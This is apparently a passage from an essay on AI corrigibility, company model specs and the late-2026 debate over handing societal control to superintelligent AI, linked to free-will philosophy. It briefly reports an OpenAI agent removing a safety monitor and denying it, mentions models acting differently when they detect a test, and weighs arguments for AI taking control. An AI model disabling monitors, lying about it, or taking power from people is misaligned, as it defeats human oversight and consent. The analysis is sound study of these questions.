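OpenAI now requires its models to be corrigible, which means that they accept monitoring, correction and shutdown by people with the authority to order them. According to 日本時事新聞, a model has to treat its own judgment as fallible even when it is confident, and should raise any disagreement through proper channels. This rule would protect patients even from a model with bad philosophy, because a model that concluded it should override them would have to tell someone and let them stop it. The protection therefore depends on how well the people who are told respond.

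Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its AI, Claude, which he describes as emphasising character and virtue. The two approaches carry different risks if a model's view of free will changes. A rule against treating predictions as decisions means much the same whatever the model believes about causes. A model trained to care about autonomy may handle new situations better, but its behaviour depends more on what it takes autonomy to be. OpenAI is moving some way towards Anthropic's approach. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover.

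### From instructions to behaviour

A document like OpenAI's Model Spec is stronger evidence of what a company wants than of what its models do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

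A model's statements about free will are also weak evidence of how it will treat people's choices. A model could write an essay against free will and still ask before ordering a cake, just as a philosopher can deny basic desert and still ask before borrowing a colleague's car. Another model could praise autonomy and then book an appointment without asking.

To test whether a model's view of free will affects its behavior, a tester would have to change that view and watch what the model does. Half the runs could begin with an argument that no choice is free, and the other half with an equally long argument about something unrelated. The model would then manage Ruth's appointments, and the tester would count how often it books the treatment she has refused. If it did so in 2 runs out of 100 after either argument, its view of free will would seem to make little difference. If the number rose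 to 20 after the argument against free choice, that would suggest the model had connected respect for refusals with libertarian freedom. The tester should also include the case in which Ruth is delirious, to see whether the model still distinguishes that refusal from her calm one.

The result would mean little if the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. Partly for this reason, OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or evaluation.

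### The dispute of November 2026

In public argument about AI, "free will" has also been used to mean people's power to make their own decisions. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November 2026, described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees had come to agree that people will hand over authority, and in many cases should, once it is safe. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had often publicly argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

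Leaders of rival companies had already attacked the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". He also said that a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

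Amodei replied the day the Axios report appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that he doesn't believe people should "surrender human free will" and that suggesting he did was "absurd". He wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Axios stood by its report.

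Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, Amodei said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Mills also quotes him as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions than AI would.

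Part of the disagreement is about what it means to hand over a decision. As Castro explains, Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, writing software or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful in Ruth's case, because an AI could invent her treatment, work out the dose and run the machine that delivers it, and she would still decide whether to have it. The distinction is harder to apply to a task that consists largely of decisions about other people, such as setting a hospital's budget.

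The two companies are also competitors. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they use slogans about human control without building anything very different. He has a commercial interest in making this criticism, as his rivals do in attacking him. By the end of the month, the two companies' official positions sounded alike. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman published with Greg Brockman on 30 November, calls for preserving "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future".

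### What they mean by free will

None of these people is arguing about whether choices have causes. Wang and Altman object to a handover because people would lose their say in how the world is run, and that objection would be the same whether or not people have libertarian free will. A handover wouldn't take libertarian free will away from anyone who had it, since someone living under an all-powerful AI could still make uncaused choices about what to eat.

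Mills also reports Elon Musk's prediction that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors". A Labrador may be healthy and adored, but it has no control over whether its owner moves house or has it neutered. Philip Pettit's account of domination describes that position well.

Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how institutions could change, gives the most detailed account of what people might lose. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argues that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers had to be willing to fight and workers had to produce something to tax, so even a tyrant had to keep enough of them on his side. A government with autonomous weapons and income from data centres might no longer need anyone's cooperation, and people could lose their power even while they continued to vote. Ball thinks no amount of scientific progress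 or economic growth is worth the resulting long-run loss of individual autonomy, and he accepts that protecting autonomy may sometimes reduce security and growth.

This kind of autonomy is a matter of bargaining power. It can increase or decrease in a deterministic world, and historians can trace its causes.

Ball also holds that individual autonomy depends on individual responsibility for misusing technology. That resembles Coates's claim that respect for people's choices and responsibility for those choices belong together, but Ball's version doesn't need basic desert. He wants harmful actions by AI systems to be traceable to a human or a human-controlled organisation. Tracing them makes it possible to stop the harm, compensate the victims and deter others, all of which Pereboom and Caruso could support.

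People can lose control without any formal transfer of power. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that in five, ten or twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. Valid consent requires information, and a vote has a similar weakness if the voters can't understand what they are approving, much like a patient's signature on a form in a language she can't read.

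### The case for handing over

Mills writes that Amodei and others think that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases, preventing disasters or keeping people from harming themselves, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars are statistically safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, or not at all.

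This argument, like Sarah Conly's case for coercion, rests on better results. Determinism would make it neither stronger nor weaker, because its premise is about how well AI performs. A believer in libertarian free will could accept it because of the accident figures, and a determinist could reject it on the grounds that results aren't all that matters.

The example of cars supports a handover of society less than it seems to. A bad driver can kill other people, so limits on driving can be justified by their right to be safe, as quarantine is. Ruth's refusal endangers nobody else. People also choose to get into a driverless taxi, and can get out at the next corner. The example would support the handover only if people could get out of that too.

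*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean afterwards, and where most of humanity would have consented.

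The question about consent is the hardest to answer. Even a unanimous vote for a permanent handover would bind people who weren't yet born. A patient can withdraw her consent to an operation until the surgeon starts, but after a permanent handover nobody could withdraw theirs. Alexander could reply that a fully aligned AI would care about all this, and might return the power or ask people what they wanted. That is possible, but it depends on what the AI understood consent to be. If it had learned that only uncaused choices count as consent, and then concluded that no choices are uncaused, it would see no reason to ask.

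In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested as one possibility an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps on principles derived from human values. An AI could reward people to encourage useful work, or to support those who look after others, without claiming that they deserve it in the basic sense. But human values also include the idea that lazy or wicked people should do badly. An AI that adopted this idea without examining it could leave people poor for traits their genes and upbringing gave them, and it would apply the idea to everyone at once.

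### Inevitable and determined

In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) gave that name to the expectation that AI will end up running companies and governments. The essay comes from a lecture at Harvard and states his own views, not OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his explanation that people in the industry agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo met a man at a large AI company who didn't prefer a handover but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and who thought nobody could now stop superintelligence from coming.

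The claim that a handover of control to AI is inevitable is closer to the fatalism of the Oedipus story, in which the outcome happens whatever anyone does, than to determinism. A determinist still has a reason to campaign against a handover, because the campaign might help prevent it. To show that a handover is inevitable, its supporters would need evidence that no such effort could succeed, for example because any company that kept people in charge would lose to one that didn't.

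Ball's evidence against the consensus is that AI has displaced people more slowly than its believers would probably have predicted five or ten years ago. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what will happen when AI is better than people at nearly everything. Ball concedes that he may be wrong, and that we may have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones.

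Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies know how unwelcome a handover would be but have nothing better to offer. The alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad. If he is right, people can refuse a handover only by refusing the technology while their refusal can still have some effect.
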